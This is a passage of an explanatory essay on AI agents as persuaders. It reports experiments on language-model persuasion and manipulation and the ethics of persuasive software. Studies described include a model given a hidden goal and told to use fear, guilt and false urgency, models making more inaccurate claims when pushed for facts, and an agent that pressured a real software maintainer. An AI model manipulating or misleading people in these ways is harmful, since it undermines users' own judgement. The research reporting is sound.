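Instructions about bargaining style made no detectable difference to price. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of this was because they had set higher asking prices. After Anthropic adjusted for those, the difference was about $1 and could have been chance. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining didn't pay significantly less either. Prompts mattered a good deal in the tournament, but competitors there had spent days refining theirs, while the employees had only mentioned a style in a short interview. Anthropic also notes that other researchers have found larger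 effects of prompting. In this market, at least, the prices an owner named and the model Anthropic assigned her both affected the result.

The market also shows how little an agent can learn about its owner in ten minutes. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Another employee wanted colleagues to think of him "as nice and not a haggler", a wish about relationships that a price limit could not express. These owners had given their agents full authority to commit, and an approval step would probably have prevented the snowboard purchase. Because the stakes were low and the participants had volunteered, their willingness to go without an approval step is weak evidence of what other people would accept.

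Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, people rated deals made by Opus agents 4.05 on average and those made by Haiku agents 4.06. Satisfaction was slightly higher with Opus, but not significantly.

The rankings are less clear. The survey asked people to rank the four runs by the full set of things they had bought and sold in each. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus run and 11 the Haiku run. Chance could easily produce such a split (p = 0.345). But in a group this small, at least 20 people would have had to prefer Opus for the result to meet the usual standard of significance, so some may well have noticed a difference that the survey could not confirm.

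They also had more information than an ordinary customer would, because the survey showed them the results of all four runs. The owner of the folding bicycle could see that one agent had sold it for $65 and another for $38. In an ordinary market, someone whose agent accepted $38 would see only that sale.

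## How software persuades and how well it works

A program that only advises its owner has to change what she believes or does, whereas an agent with authority to commit can close a deal without changing her mind. The term "persuasive technology" is more useful if it covers only interactive systems designed to change what their users think or do. *Persuasive Computers*, an early paper on the subject, defines a persuasive computer more broadly, as an interactive technology that changes a person's attitudes or behaviour. Taken literally, that definition includes a navigation program that crashes, because the crash changes its user's behaviour by leaving her to find her own way.

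*Persuasive Technology*, by the Stanford researcher B. J. Fogg, lists six advantages that computers have over human persuaders. They are persistent, allow anonymity, handle huge volumes of data, use many modalities (such as text, sound and moving pictures), run software that can scale, and can be ubiquitous. A passenger who prefers the toll motorway will probably stop mentioning it after the driver has refused twice, but a navigation program can suggest it every morning for a year and search her past trips for situations in which she tends to agree. Scale also makes very small effects worth pursuing. If a suggestion changes one trip in a hundred, making it 200,000 times a day brings in 2,000 extra tolls a day.

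When Fogg began in the early 1990s, he first had to prove by experiment that computers could change behaviour. In one experiment, according to MIT Technology Review (2010), people were willing to do more work if the computer gave them flattering feedback. In 2010 he told the magazine that the web was about influence, not information. Experiments with language models have since shown that giving people information is itself an effective way to influence them.

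### What the techniques act on

Persuasive techniques differ in what they act on. The table shows how the navigation program might use each kind to promote the motorway.

| What the technique acts on | What the program might do |
|---|---|
| Reasons and evidence | Point out that the motorway has fewer junctions and more predictable travel times |
| Emotion | Remind the driver of last winter's accidents on the river road |
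| Social cues | Tell her that most drivers are taking the motorway, and praise her when she does |
| Defaults and timing | Select the motorway unless she objects, and ask her just before the exit |
| Adaptation to the individual | Stress punctuality on days when her calendar has an early meeting |

These techniques overlap. For example, last winter's accidents are both evidence about the river road and a reason to fear it. Adaptation is mostly a way of choosing among the other techniques, since the program needs something to adapt. A default contains no message, so it isn't persuasion in the strict sense, which requires communication, but it can determine which road someone takes just as surely as a message can.

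Social cues can persuade because people respond socially to computers, as Fogg argued. *Advancing Typology of Computer Supported Influence* (Stibe, 2015) describes computers as tools, media and social actors. A navigation program is a tool when it makes one route easier to take, a medium when it displays the traffic, and a social actor when it praises the driver.

Displaying an option prominently may do little by itself to make people choose it. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, people who saw sponsored books near the top of a search page chose one about as often as they would have by picking at random, and far less often than people who shopped with a model instructed to persuade them. But these shoppers had time to look around, and prominence may matter more when people don't, such as when a driver is approaching an exit.

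### Facts in bulk

Researchers have measured persuasion by language models mostly on political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a language model, and rated the statement again. The experiments used 19 models and 707 issues, balanced between left and right. The researchers instructed the model to argue for a particular position using one of eight randomly assigned strategies. Conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes.

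The researchers compared these people's final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. On average, a conversation raised agreement with the model's position by 9.4 points. This average doesn't show directly how many people changed sides, because a few large shifts could produce the same figure as many small ones. A conversation with a model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

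The next table shows how much various changes to the model added to the effect.

| Change | Extra persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, the same size but with different later training | 3.5 |
| Choosing the reply that a second model predicts will persuade most (open models) | 2.3 |
| The same method with commercial models | 0.6 |
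| Training a model to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations | 0.3 (could be chance) |
| Instructions to supply facts and evidence, compared with a plain instruction to persuade | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the individual | 0.4 |

Post-training, the training a model gets after learning from a large general body of text, could thus matter more than size. Larger commercial models were not reliably more persuasive, perhaps because each company trains its models differently. For the method in the third row, the researchers trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how replies would change people's opinions, then used it to pick one of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. An organisation therefore doesn't need the largest model to persuade people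 well.

Personalisation helped less than many people had feared. The models received a participant's first rating and the reasons for it, and in some tests also nine facts such as age and party. No form of personalisation added more than one point. However, the models had only the information a short questionnaire can collect, while a navigation program may have records of years of trips.

Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best of the eight strategies. Telling it to appeal to listeners' moral values worked less well than simply telling it to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This correlation comes from only eight sets of instructions, which also changed other things about the conversations, so it can't prove that the claims caused the extra persuasion.

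When the models supplied more facts, they also made more errors. An AI fact-checker whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals judged 81 per cent of the models' claims accurate overall. When instructed to supply facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62 per cent were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than ten, of which 78 per cent were accurate. By these figures, the instruction to supply facts roughly doubled the number of accurate claims per conversation but raised the number of inaccurate ones from about two to more than nine.

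Falsehood itself doesn't seem to have persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. They estimate that a model with the most persuasive combination of settings would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average.

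### Debaters and canvassers

An effect of nine or ten points is hard to judge without a human comparison. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides that comparison through four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, either a human or one of several leading models argued for one of ten British policy positions. The people being persuaded were not told whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The table shows how many points the humans moved opinion, compared with a neutral conversation, and how many points further the AI moved it.

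| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | Humans' effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | No special selection; small bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | The best of 1,154 online workers after four rounds | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | At least semi-finalists in a major international competition; about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
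| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers; saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the positions they expected to argue best, and both the debaters and the tournament winners could win up to £1,000. Of the people who initially opposed a position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group.

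In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for coaching. They practised against the AI, saw how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the other person, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, though the improvement could be due to chance, and the AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger.

The AI normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54. The researchers then made it write messages about as short and as slowly as theirs, and it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

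This is stronger evidence than the earlier correlation, because the researchers imposed the limit themselves. But the limit reduced length, speed and claims together, so we can't tell which of them mattered. The AI's advantage may also be smaller when people can prepare their messages. In these experiments, the humans couldn't paste text or start typing before the other person replied, although campaign workers can do both.

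Listeners were also poor at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt that the persuader had lied. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. A driver may be able to check three facts about the motorway from experience, but if she hears 37, her own judgement probably contributes less to what she believes, even though the program has only given her reasons.

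In the fourth experiment, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. The model had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve.

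That makes the model more than three times as effective as the canvassers, but the ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is more certain, though it was measured for only one charity and one model, in typed conversation. Canvassers may do better in person.

### Manipulating more often and manipulating successfully

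The models in these experiments had instructions to persuade, and some of what they wrote may have been manipulative. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), studies manipulation separately. It distinguishes a model's propensity to manipulate (how often it uses manipulative techniques) from its efficacy (how often people change their beliefs or behaviour).

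Researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some read cards that favoured one side, and others talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of promoting one side. The researchers also instructed the model to use manipulative techniques with one group of these participants, and not to deceive anyone or invent information with the other.

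To measure propensity, an AI classifier checked the policy conversations for eight techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, pressure to conform, and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. At least one appeared in 30.3 per cent of the model's replies when it was told to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when it was given only the hidden goal.

In the table, efficacy is the share of people who started on the opposite side and ended on the side that the cards or the model promoted.

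| Subject | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Food supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |

When the model was instructed to manipulate people on public policy, more than three times as many of its replies contained manipulative techniques, but the share of people who changed sides rose by only three percentage points, which could be chance. The instructions had a clear effect on people only when the topic was supplements. Akbulut and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how often a model uses manipulative techniques (propensity) separately from how well they work (efficacy). A company that counted only suspicious phrases could miss a model that uses few of them but changes many minds.

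People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely in those where it disparaged some group or cast doubt on other sources of information. But the researchers didn't assign these techniques at random. The model may have used fear and guilt when someone was already resisting, which would make those appeals look less effective than they were.

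The topics are also hard to compare. The supplement cards resembled customer reviews and were unusually persuasive, which left the model less room to improve on them. Participants found the model less helpful and more repetitive on health, possibly because its safety training made it cautious.

Participants in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, for instance, they were more likely to act in line with the goal the model or cards promoted, but less likely to become more certain of a view they already held. British and American participants differed less often. These comparisons show that results from one country may not hold in another. They don't show that the model itself was more persuasive in any of the three countries, because they combine people who talked to the model with people who read the cards.

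### From opinion to action

A change of opinion doesn't always lead to action. In the DeepMind experiments, talking to the model made people more likely to stake a bonus on their chosen investment (60 to 62 per cent did, compared with 52 per cent of those who read the cards). With supplements, the model instructed to manipulate changed more people's preferences but didn't clearly change what they bought. About one person in ten gave up some of a bonus for a trial pack, whether or not they had talked to the model.

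*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) compared opinions and actions more directly, using eight real petitions and 14,779 British adults. Signing required participants to open a separate website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive updates. A conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

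The second study also compared eight strategies. Supplying information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions, but it increased signatures the least, by 16.2 points. Getting people to plan how they would act increased signatures by 21.2 points, and letting the model mix all the strategies increased them the most, by 23.7 points.

In both studies, the conditions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was close to zero across 15 conditions in the first study and weak across eight in the second. With so few conditions, a moderate relation could easily go undetected, so the result doesn't prove that opinion and action are unrelated. But it does mean that a ranking of persuasive techniques by their effect on opinion may not hold for behaviour.

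Hackenburg and colleagues' explanation is that opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures increased mainly among people who already had. Supporters need a prompt to act more than another argument. Similarly, a driver who already leans towards the motorway might respond to a well-timed reminder, while one who prefers the river road would first need a reason to change her mind.

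Giving a signature or a few pence is a small commitment, so it doesn't show how people would respond to a request to change their vote, their medical treatment or their savings.

### Outside the experiment

Persuasion also fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. A follow-up in September 2026 drew answers from 2,782 participants in the contest with debaters and canvassers, five to ten months after their conversations about policy. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, a remainder that could be due to chance. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

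How long the effect of persuasion has to last depends on the decision. If a campaign talks to voters in spring, the effect has to last until the autumn election, while the effect of a shopping assistant has to last only until the customer pays.

Payment is another difference from ordinary life. It probably explains why many participants in the 2025 experiments started talking, but not why they continued, since they earned their fee after two exchanges and stayed for seven on average. The DeepMind experiments required at least five exchanges. Few people might choose to spend a quarter of an hour discussing a policy with a chatbot unpaid.

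The number of people who take part matters as much as the effect on each person. If a conversation moves opinion by 10 points but only 2 per cent of the public has one, average opinion moves by 0.2 points. Doubling either the model's persuasiveness or its audience would raise that to 0.4. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that audience size varies far more than persuasiveness, and that reaching people may be the greater obstacle.

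Each experimental conversation also covered one assigned subject, and the model had a single aim. In everyday use, people choose the subject, move between several, consult other sources and come back the next day. Repeated conversations might sustain or strengthen an effect, but people might also grow wary, as drivers did when selfish advice kept making them late. Nobody yet knows which is more common. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on an agent that had pressured a real software maintainer, who refused.

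A program that people already use every day has fewer of these obstacles. The driver opens her navigation program each morning because she needs directions, so its operator doesn't have to pay her to listen. If one reason fails today, the program can try another tomorrow. Its effect on her only has to last until she takes the exit.

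## When it is wrong for software to persuade its user

How well software persuades its user doesn't settle whether the persuasion is acceptable. A navigation program that falsely reports a crash on the river road wrongs a driver even if she ignores the report, while a true report may send every driver to the motorway without harming any of them. Philosophers and designers have proposed other tests, based on what the designer would accept, what the user would agree to, or what the user is aware of.

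### Eight principles for designers

Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander (1999), in *Toward an Ethics of Persuasive Technology*, drew up eight principles for people who build software to change what others think or do:

1. The intended outcome must be one that would be ethical without the technology or the persuasion.
2. The motives must be ones that would be acceptable in a human persuader.
3. Designers must take responsibility for every reasonably predictable outcome.
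4. They must respect users' privacy at least as much as their own.
5. They must look closely at any design that passes personal information to a third party.
6. They should disclose their motives, methods and intended outcomes, unless disclosure would significantly undermine an otherwise ethical goal.
7. The technology must not misinform.
8. Designers should never try to persuade anyone of something that they would not consent to be persuaded of themselves.

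Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander justify most of these rules by the benefits of always following them. They also suggest treating the rules as risk factors. A design that breaks one rule needs closer scrutiny but isn't necessarily wrong, and the risk grows with each additional rule it breaks.

To explain the second principle, they imagine three people who each urge a stranger to eat more fruit and vegetables. One wants him to be healthier, one wants more income for the family farm, and one hopes he will eat something rotten and fall ill. They consider the first motive praiseworthy, the third objectionable and the second more or less neutral, so the judgment of the farmer depends more on his methods and the outcome. The operator of our driver's navigation program has a financial motive like the farmer's, because it earns a fee for each car on the motorway. If it discloses the fee, gives only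 true reasons and takes responsibility for the lost time, it may satisfy the first seven principles even when the motorway takes six minutes longer.

### Who answers for what happens

By Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander's reasoning, the driver is responsible for her choice because she was free to refuse, but the operator is responsible too. They hold that if one person persuades another to commit murder, both are responsible, and the persuasion doesn't reduce the killer's share. They don't blame the machine, since computers had shown no ability to form intentions of their own. If a slot machine with an enticing story leads people to gamble away their savings, its makers and owners are responsible for its methods and share responsibility for the gambling with the gamblers.

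The designer's own responsibility depends on what the designer intended and could have foreseen.

| Outcome | If it is good | If it is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | Designer deserves praise | Designer is at fault |
| Unintended but reasonably predictable | Designer is not responsible | Designer is at fault |
| Unintended and not reasonably predictable | Designer is not responsible | Designer is not responsible |

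One of their examples is a doll that cries like a real baby, meant to persuade teenagers not to become parents. It might cry the night before a college entrance exam, or a student might enjoy looking after it and want a baby sooner. They consider both outcomes predictable and want the designer to prepare for them, perhaps with an emergency switch or a teacher's supervision. But they don't blame a person who gives a stranger advice about fruit if the stranger follows it and dies of a rare allergy to kumquats.

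Software makes the kumquat case harder, because an outcome that is unlikely for one person can be nearly certain to happen to someone in a large group. If one person in a million has a dangerous allergy to kumquats, someone advising a single stranger to eat them can reasonably overlook it. The makers of an app that urges ten million people to eat them should expect about ten dangerous reactions.

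A harm can also become predictable after a product's release. Jacobs (2019), in *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people*, describes Elisa, an imaginary woman in her early twenties who exercises compulsively to burn calories. She uses MyFitnessPal, a real app that counts calories, awards badges and lets users compare their achievements. Jacobs cites research finding that many people with eating disorders use the app and that it is perceived as contributing to their symptoms. The app's makers intended to help people reach a healthy weight, but once they could know of such findings, continued harm would belong in the table's row where designers are at fault.

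### Would the designer accept it?

The eighth principle, which Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander call the golden rule of persuasion, has an obvious weakness because designers and users want different things. A designer who likes wide roads and doesn't mind a longer trip would let a program persuade him to take the motorway, so the rule allows him to persuade a driver to take it even if that driver wants to get home six minutes sooner.

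The rule can also forbid too much. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander describe a father who smokes a pack a day and designs a program to persuade his son to stop, though he would not consent to the same persuasion. They treat this conflict as a reason to examine the design more carefully, especially since addiction may explain his refusal, but they don't conclude that the program is wrong.

They support the golden rule with John Rawls's idea of a "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose rules without knowing who they will be in society. A designer who didn't know whether he would be the persuader or the persuaded would want both to benefit, which is a better test than his own tastes. In the route experiment by Azaria and colleagues, the milder adviser would pass because both sides gained, while the more selfish one would fail because only the program did. A designer can't make this comparison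 by reflection alone, because it requires data on what users gain.

Another remedy is to ask what the user would accept. Jacobs limits her discussion to persuasion where the user would reasonably consent to both the ends (what the technology tries to get the user to do) and the means (how it does so). Our driver might accept the end of leaving the house on time but reject false countdowns as a means.

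Even consent to both may not be enough. Another of Jacobs's imaginary users, Miriam, is 88 and lives alone. Her pill bottle flashes when she should take her medicine, which she finds useful. With her permission, the company can also report to her doctors and family on how well she keeps to the schedule. Miriam may feel unable to refuse because she depends on her family's care, although they could use the reports to decide that she belongs in a nursing home. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander call a device that tells people only about themselves a "little sister" and one that tells others about them a "big brother". The bottle becomes a big brother when it starts sending reports, so Miriam may need a separate, easy way to refuse them.

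Elisa's case raises a different difficulty, because she may sincerely want to lose weight and may like the badges. Jacobs therefore also requires persuasion to serve a person's best interests and fit that person's own goals. Someone then has to judge what Elisa's interests are, and the designer is again best placed to do so.

### Which controls a user needs

In *User Autonomy*, Friedman and Nissenbaum (1996) define autonomy as the capability to act on one's own decisions, guided by one's own reasons, desires and goals. They describe a colleague, Jim, who had video-conferencing equipment installed in his office and discovered after the first call that neither the camera nor the microphone had an off switch. He attached an index card to the camera as a flap and sewed a small felt bag to muffle the microphone.

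In Friedman and Nissenbaum's framework, users can lose autonomy when a control is missing or too complicated to use, when the system hides how it works, or when its makers describe it falsely. A mail filter may sort messages well and still leave its user unable to find out why it deleted one. By these standards, our driver needs a control she can find and use to turn off route suggestions, an honest description of the program, and an explanation of why it ranks the motorway first.

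More control isn't always better for the user. *Software Agents and User Autonomy* (Friedman and Nissenbaum, 1997) also considers justifiable limits on autonomy. At a workshop Friedman and Nissenbaum organised, one designer described software that taught students to start a ship's steam plant. Students who tried different sequences came to understand the plant well, but the US Navy wanted them all to learn one procedure. A standard procedure helps crews who change posts often and may have to work under stress.

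These controls protect people well against a camera but less well against a message. Jim's flap stops anyone from watching him, but switching off suggestions doesn't help a driver with one she has already read. To judge that suggestion, she needs to know how the program is meant to influence her.

### Manipulation as hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. An influence is covert if she isn't conscious of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to understand what was affecting her.

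Some philosophers define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, some as pressure that falls short of coercion, and some as trickery. Susser and colleagues distinguish their view from all three. It is closest to the third, but they try to say more exactly what the trick consists of. They consider lying only one kind of manipulation, because a program can also exploit an emotion or a mental shortcut without stating anything false.

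On this account, persuasion and coercion are both done openly. A driver whom the program threatens knows what it is doing and resents it, whereas a driver it has manipulated doesn't understand why she chose as she did. Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation damages her autonomy because she may pursue ends she didn't choose or act for reasons that aren't really her own.

A message can influence someone in a hidden way even if nothing in its wording is hidden. Susser and colleagues see nothing manipulative in a doctor's advertisement on a health website. But they would condemn a psychiatrist's advertisement that appeared only to people the software classed as probably depressed, at the hours when it predicted they would feel worst. The wording could be the same in both cases, but in the second the reader doesn't know why she is seeing the advertisement at that moment.

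They think software suits this kind of influence because it can collect records that reveal people's weaknesses, change what each person sees, and become so familiar that users stop noticing it. Someone who opens a navigation program every morning looks at the road and the arrival time, and may not notice that the program now preselects the motorway.

### Pressure that works in the open

Some influence exploits a weakness without hiding anything. When Uber drivers try to log off, the app may remind them how close they are to an earnings goal. According to Susser and colleagues, this exploits people's desire to keep making progress towards a goal. Suppose a driver knows exactly why the message appears, resents it, and still works another hour because she is ten dollars short. Philosophers who define manipulation as bypassing reason, or as pressure, could say that the app manipulated her, while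 those who think manipulation has to be hidden would say it did not.

Susser and colleagues reply that open guilt trips and temptations are usually failed attempts at hidden ones. They argue that once a person knows about an influence, she can take it into account like any other. They acknowledge that many gig workers probably understand such tactics, so not every use of them is manipulation.

Susser and colleagues' reply assumes that people can correct for an influence they know about. But in the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and "Sponsored" labels didn't significantly reduce the share of shoppers who chose a sponsored book. Susser and colleagues could answer that part of the influence was still hidden, because the labels revealed which books had sponsors but not how the model was promoting them. Testing this answer would require an experiment that also disclosed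 the model's tactics.

Being open about its purpose keeps the Uber app from deceiving the driver, but the app still seems to wrong her by using a weakness of hers for the company's benefit. So a designer can't make such a message fair just by making it more visible.

The account also requires intention, which is hard to identify in software that learns. Suppose the operator rewards its program for every motorway trip, and the program finds by trial and error that drivers agree most often when it asks just before the exit. Nobody chose to exploit the drivers' haste, but the operator intended to get more cars onto the motorway and could have predicted that the program would find such a tactic. Under the third principle of 1999, the operator would be responsible for the tactic, whether or not we call it manipulation.

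### What disclosure costs

If influence is wrong because it is hidden, disclosing it should solve the problem, but disclosure may also make persuasion less effective. In *Means based adaptive persuasive systems*, Kaptein, Duplinsky and Markopoulos (2011) found across two studies that disclosing the intention to persuade could reduce compliance, while involving users in selecting the strategy could increase it. Using the single right strategy for a situation also worked better than using several at once.

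The sixth principle requires designers to disclose their methods unless doing so would significantly undermine an ethical goal. This exception makes the rule largely ineffective, because designers must disclose a method only when knowing about it would make little difference to how users behave. It also lets designers judge whether the goal is ethical.

Officials have found the same exception attractive. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning*, discuss a report on nudges, which are changes in how choices are presented, meant to influence what people choose. According to the report, fuller disclosure was preferable on purely ethical grounds, but it was enough if people could tell that a nudge was being used, partly because saying more might make the nudge less effective. They also quote the philosopher Luc Bovens, who wrote that defaults "typically work best in the dark".

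Later evidence on defaults gives less support to that worry. *Transparency effects on policy compliance* reviews the few experiments that existed when it appeared, including one by Loewenstein and colleagues on hypothetical decisions about end-of-life care, and reports mainly null effects. It argues that volunteering information about a default might even strengthen it, because people may find someone who discloses it more convincing. This doesn't contradict Kaptein and colleagues, who studied other strategies. A default can still save a person effort after she knows about it, but praise may lose its effect once she knows why the program is praising her.

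Comparing a message's effect with and without disclosure can show how much of that effect depends on users not knowing how the message works and what it is for. Suppose 50 of 100 drivers take the motorway without any message, 70 do after a message, and 60 do if the message also explains its method and purpose. Disclosure has then halved the message's effect, from 20 extra drivers to 10.

That result would justify suspicion, but it would not prove the method unfair, because some drivers may resent any attempt to influence them and reject a route they would otherwise have liked. An unchanged figure of 70 would not prove the method fair either, as the case of the Uber driver illustrates. But a driver who chooses the method herself, for example by asking her phone to nag her about leaving on time, knows about it in advance and has little reason to complain. Kaptein and colleagues' results suggest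 that this may also make the method work better.

### A lie for the user's own good

Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander imagine a bathroom scale that shows a teenage girl a weight below her real one, to reduce her risk of an eating disorder. They reject this deception even though its motive and intended outcome are good. If another scale shows a different weight, she will stop believing the first one and may come to mistrust all persuasive technology. People don't expect false readings from a measuring device, whereas they know other people sometimes lie and look for signs of it.

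This objection depends on the chance of discovery, which grows with the number of users. Suppose the lie gives each girl a benefit of 1, and discovering it would do her 5 in harm through lost trust. If a single girl has a one in a thousand chance of finding out, the expected harm is 0.005, so the lie looks worthwhile. But if 1,000 girls use the scale and would all hear about the lie if one of them found out, the chance of discovery is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The expected harm to each girl is then more than three times the benefit.

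The lie could be a problem even if the girl never discovered it. She might give the false weight to a doctor who needs it to calculate a dose. She would also be making decisions about food and exercise based on a number that somebody else had chosen for its effect on her.

Susser and colleagues regard this as a harm in itself, even if she becomes healthier. They compare it to the experience of a person who has struggled with a bad habit all his life and finds one day that it has vanished. He would be pleased, but also confused and suspicious, because he would no longer understand his own behaviour. They allow that the benefit may sometimes outweigh the harm, for instance when manipulation is the only way to save someone in immediate danger. Jacobs adopts their definition but calls manipulation always impermissible, so even an emergency couldn't justify the lie. The scale would be hard to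 justify even under Susser and colleagues' exception, since nobody has shown that an honest scale and a conversation with a doctor would fail.

The same reasoning applies to an adviser that deliberately gives worse advice at first to win its user's trust. The user may end up richer, but this approach is acceptable only if she has agreed to receive something other than the best advice available.

Emotional appeals need different treatment, because an emotion can be a sensible response to a fact. If the river road is icy and two cars slid off it last night, a program that tells the driver this may both frighten and inform her. Susser and colleagues include emotions in their idea of good deliberation. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander object to exaggerated fears, even when the persuader only wants people to eat more fruit.

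Smids (2011), in *Toward a Philosophy and Ethics of Persuasive Technology*, offers a way to judge such appeals, based on a psychological model with two routes to persuasion. On the central route a person thinks about the reasons, and on the peripheral route she responds to something else, such as a friendly voice. Smids argues that persuasion must leave the central route open, even if she doesn't take it. A warning at breakfast about icy roads leaves it open because she can check the weather. The same warning three seconds before the exit hardly does, even if it is true, because she has almost no time to think.

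### Can a program be neutral?

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea of nudging, defend it partly by arguing that influence is unavoidable. As Susser and colleagues summarise the argument, anyone who designs a menu or an app affects what people choose, so designers might as well steer people towards what is good for them. For example, a cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, and it might as well be the healthy food.

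The premise that neutrality is impossible is largely true of our navigation program, which has to list one road first. But that doesn't make every influence equally acceptable. The program doesn't have to invent a crash or leave out the river road. Susser and colleagues mention free trials that turn into paid subscriptions unless the user cancels, one of several designs that some people want legislators to ban. A company that offers such a trial can't use the premise as an excuse, because it could ask before charging.

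Even where some influence is unavoidable, the designer doesn't have to control its direction. Suppose the road at the top of the list gains 60 drivers in every 1,000 because of its position. If the operator always lists the motorway first, the motorway gains those 60. If the program picks the order at random, each road gains about 30, and the two effects cancel out. Position still influences individual drivers, but it no longer serves the operator. The program could also list the faster road first, which would use the effect for an aim most drivers share, and say so in a few words above the list.

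Susser and colleagues judge nudges by whether they are hidden and whether they exploit a weakness or help to correct it. Nutrition labels pass because they give people information and encourage them to think. They think a cafeteria's arrangement of food is plausibly manipulative, though perhaps justified. A sign explaining the arrangement would make the nudge less hidden, but hungry customers might still take whatever was in front of them.

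### Asking people about lies and guilt

Researchers have also asked the public what kinds of persuasion it finds acceptable. Guerini, Pianesi and Stock (2014), in *Is it morally acceptable for a system to lie to persuade me?*, adapted the trolley problem, a set of philosophical puzzles in which someone can save several people by letting one die. Participants judged what someone said to urge a man named Alex to act, rather than the act itself.

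In the first of three situations, Alex can divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a track where it will kill one. In the second, he can save the five only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. In the third, pushing the man would stop a train carrying a deadly virus towards a bomb, saving half of the world's population.

A voice then shouts to Alex over an intercom. Some participants read that it belonged to a stationmaster, others that it came from an intelligent surveillance system. The voice uses one of four strategies. In the plain argument, it tells Alex that one person will die and five will live. In the positive appeal, it adds that he will become a hero, and in the negative appeal, that he will feel guilty for the rest of his life if he does nothing. The fourth strategy is a lie. In the footbridge case, the voice claims that the man's weight will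 trigger an electronic brake and that he can't die from such a fall.

The participants were 124 psychology students at a university in northern Italy, three quarters of them women. Each judged all 12 combinations of situation and strategy. The table shows how many found the voice's words morally acceptable.

| Situation | Argument | Lie | Positive emotion | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
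| Diverting the trolley | 60% | 62% | 44% | 23% |
| Footbridge | 43% | 40% | 35% | 22% |
| Virus | 65% | 61% | 31% | 29% |
| All three | 57% | 55% | 37% | 24% |

Overall, the students accepted 43 per cent of the messages. Whether the voice was human or machine made no significant difference, but with about 62 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest one.

Each emotional message contained the full plain argument plus one more remark. Adding the promise of heroism lowered acceptance from 57 to 37 per cent, and adding the threat of guilt lowered it to 24 per cent. The lie removed the most important fact, that a man would die, but hardly lowered acceptance.

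This ranking is nearly the opposite of what the hidden-influence account would suggest. The lie hides from Alex that he is about to kill someone, while the threat of guilt is open. Guerini and colleagues suggest that people tolerate the lie because Alex, acting on a false belief, isn't responsible for the death, and the liar takes all the blame. The students may also have felt it was kinder to deceive Alex than to burden him. They weren't asked for their reasons, so both explanations are guesses.

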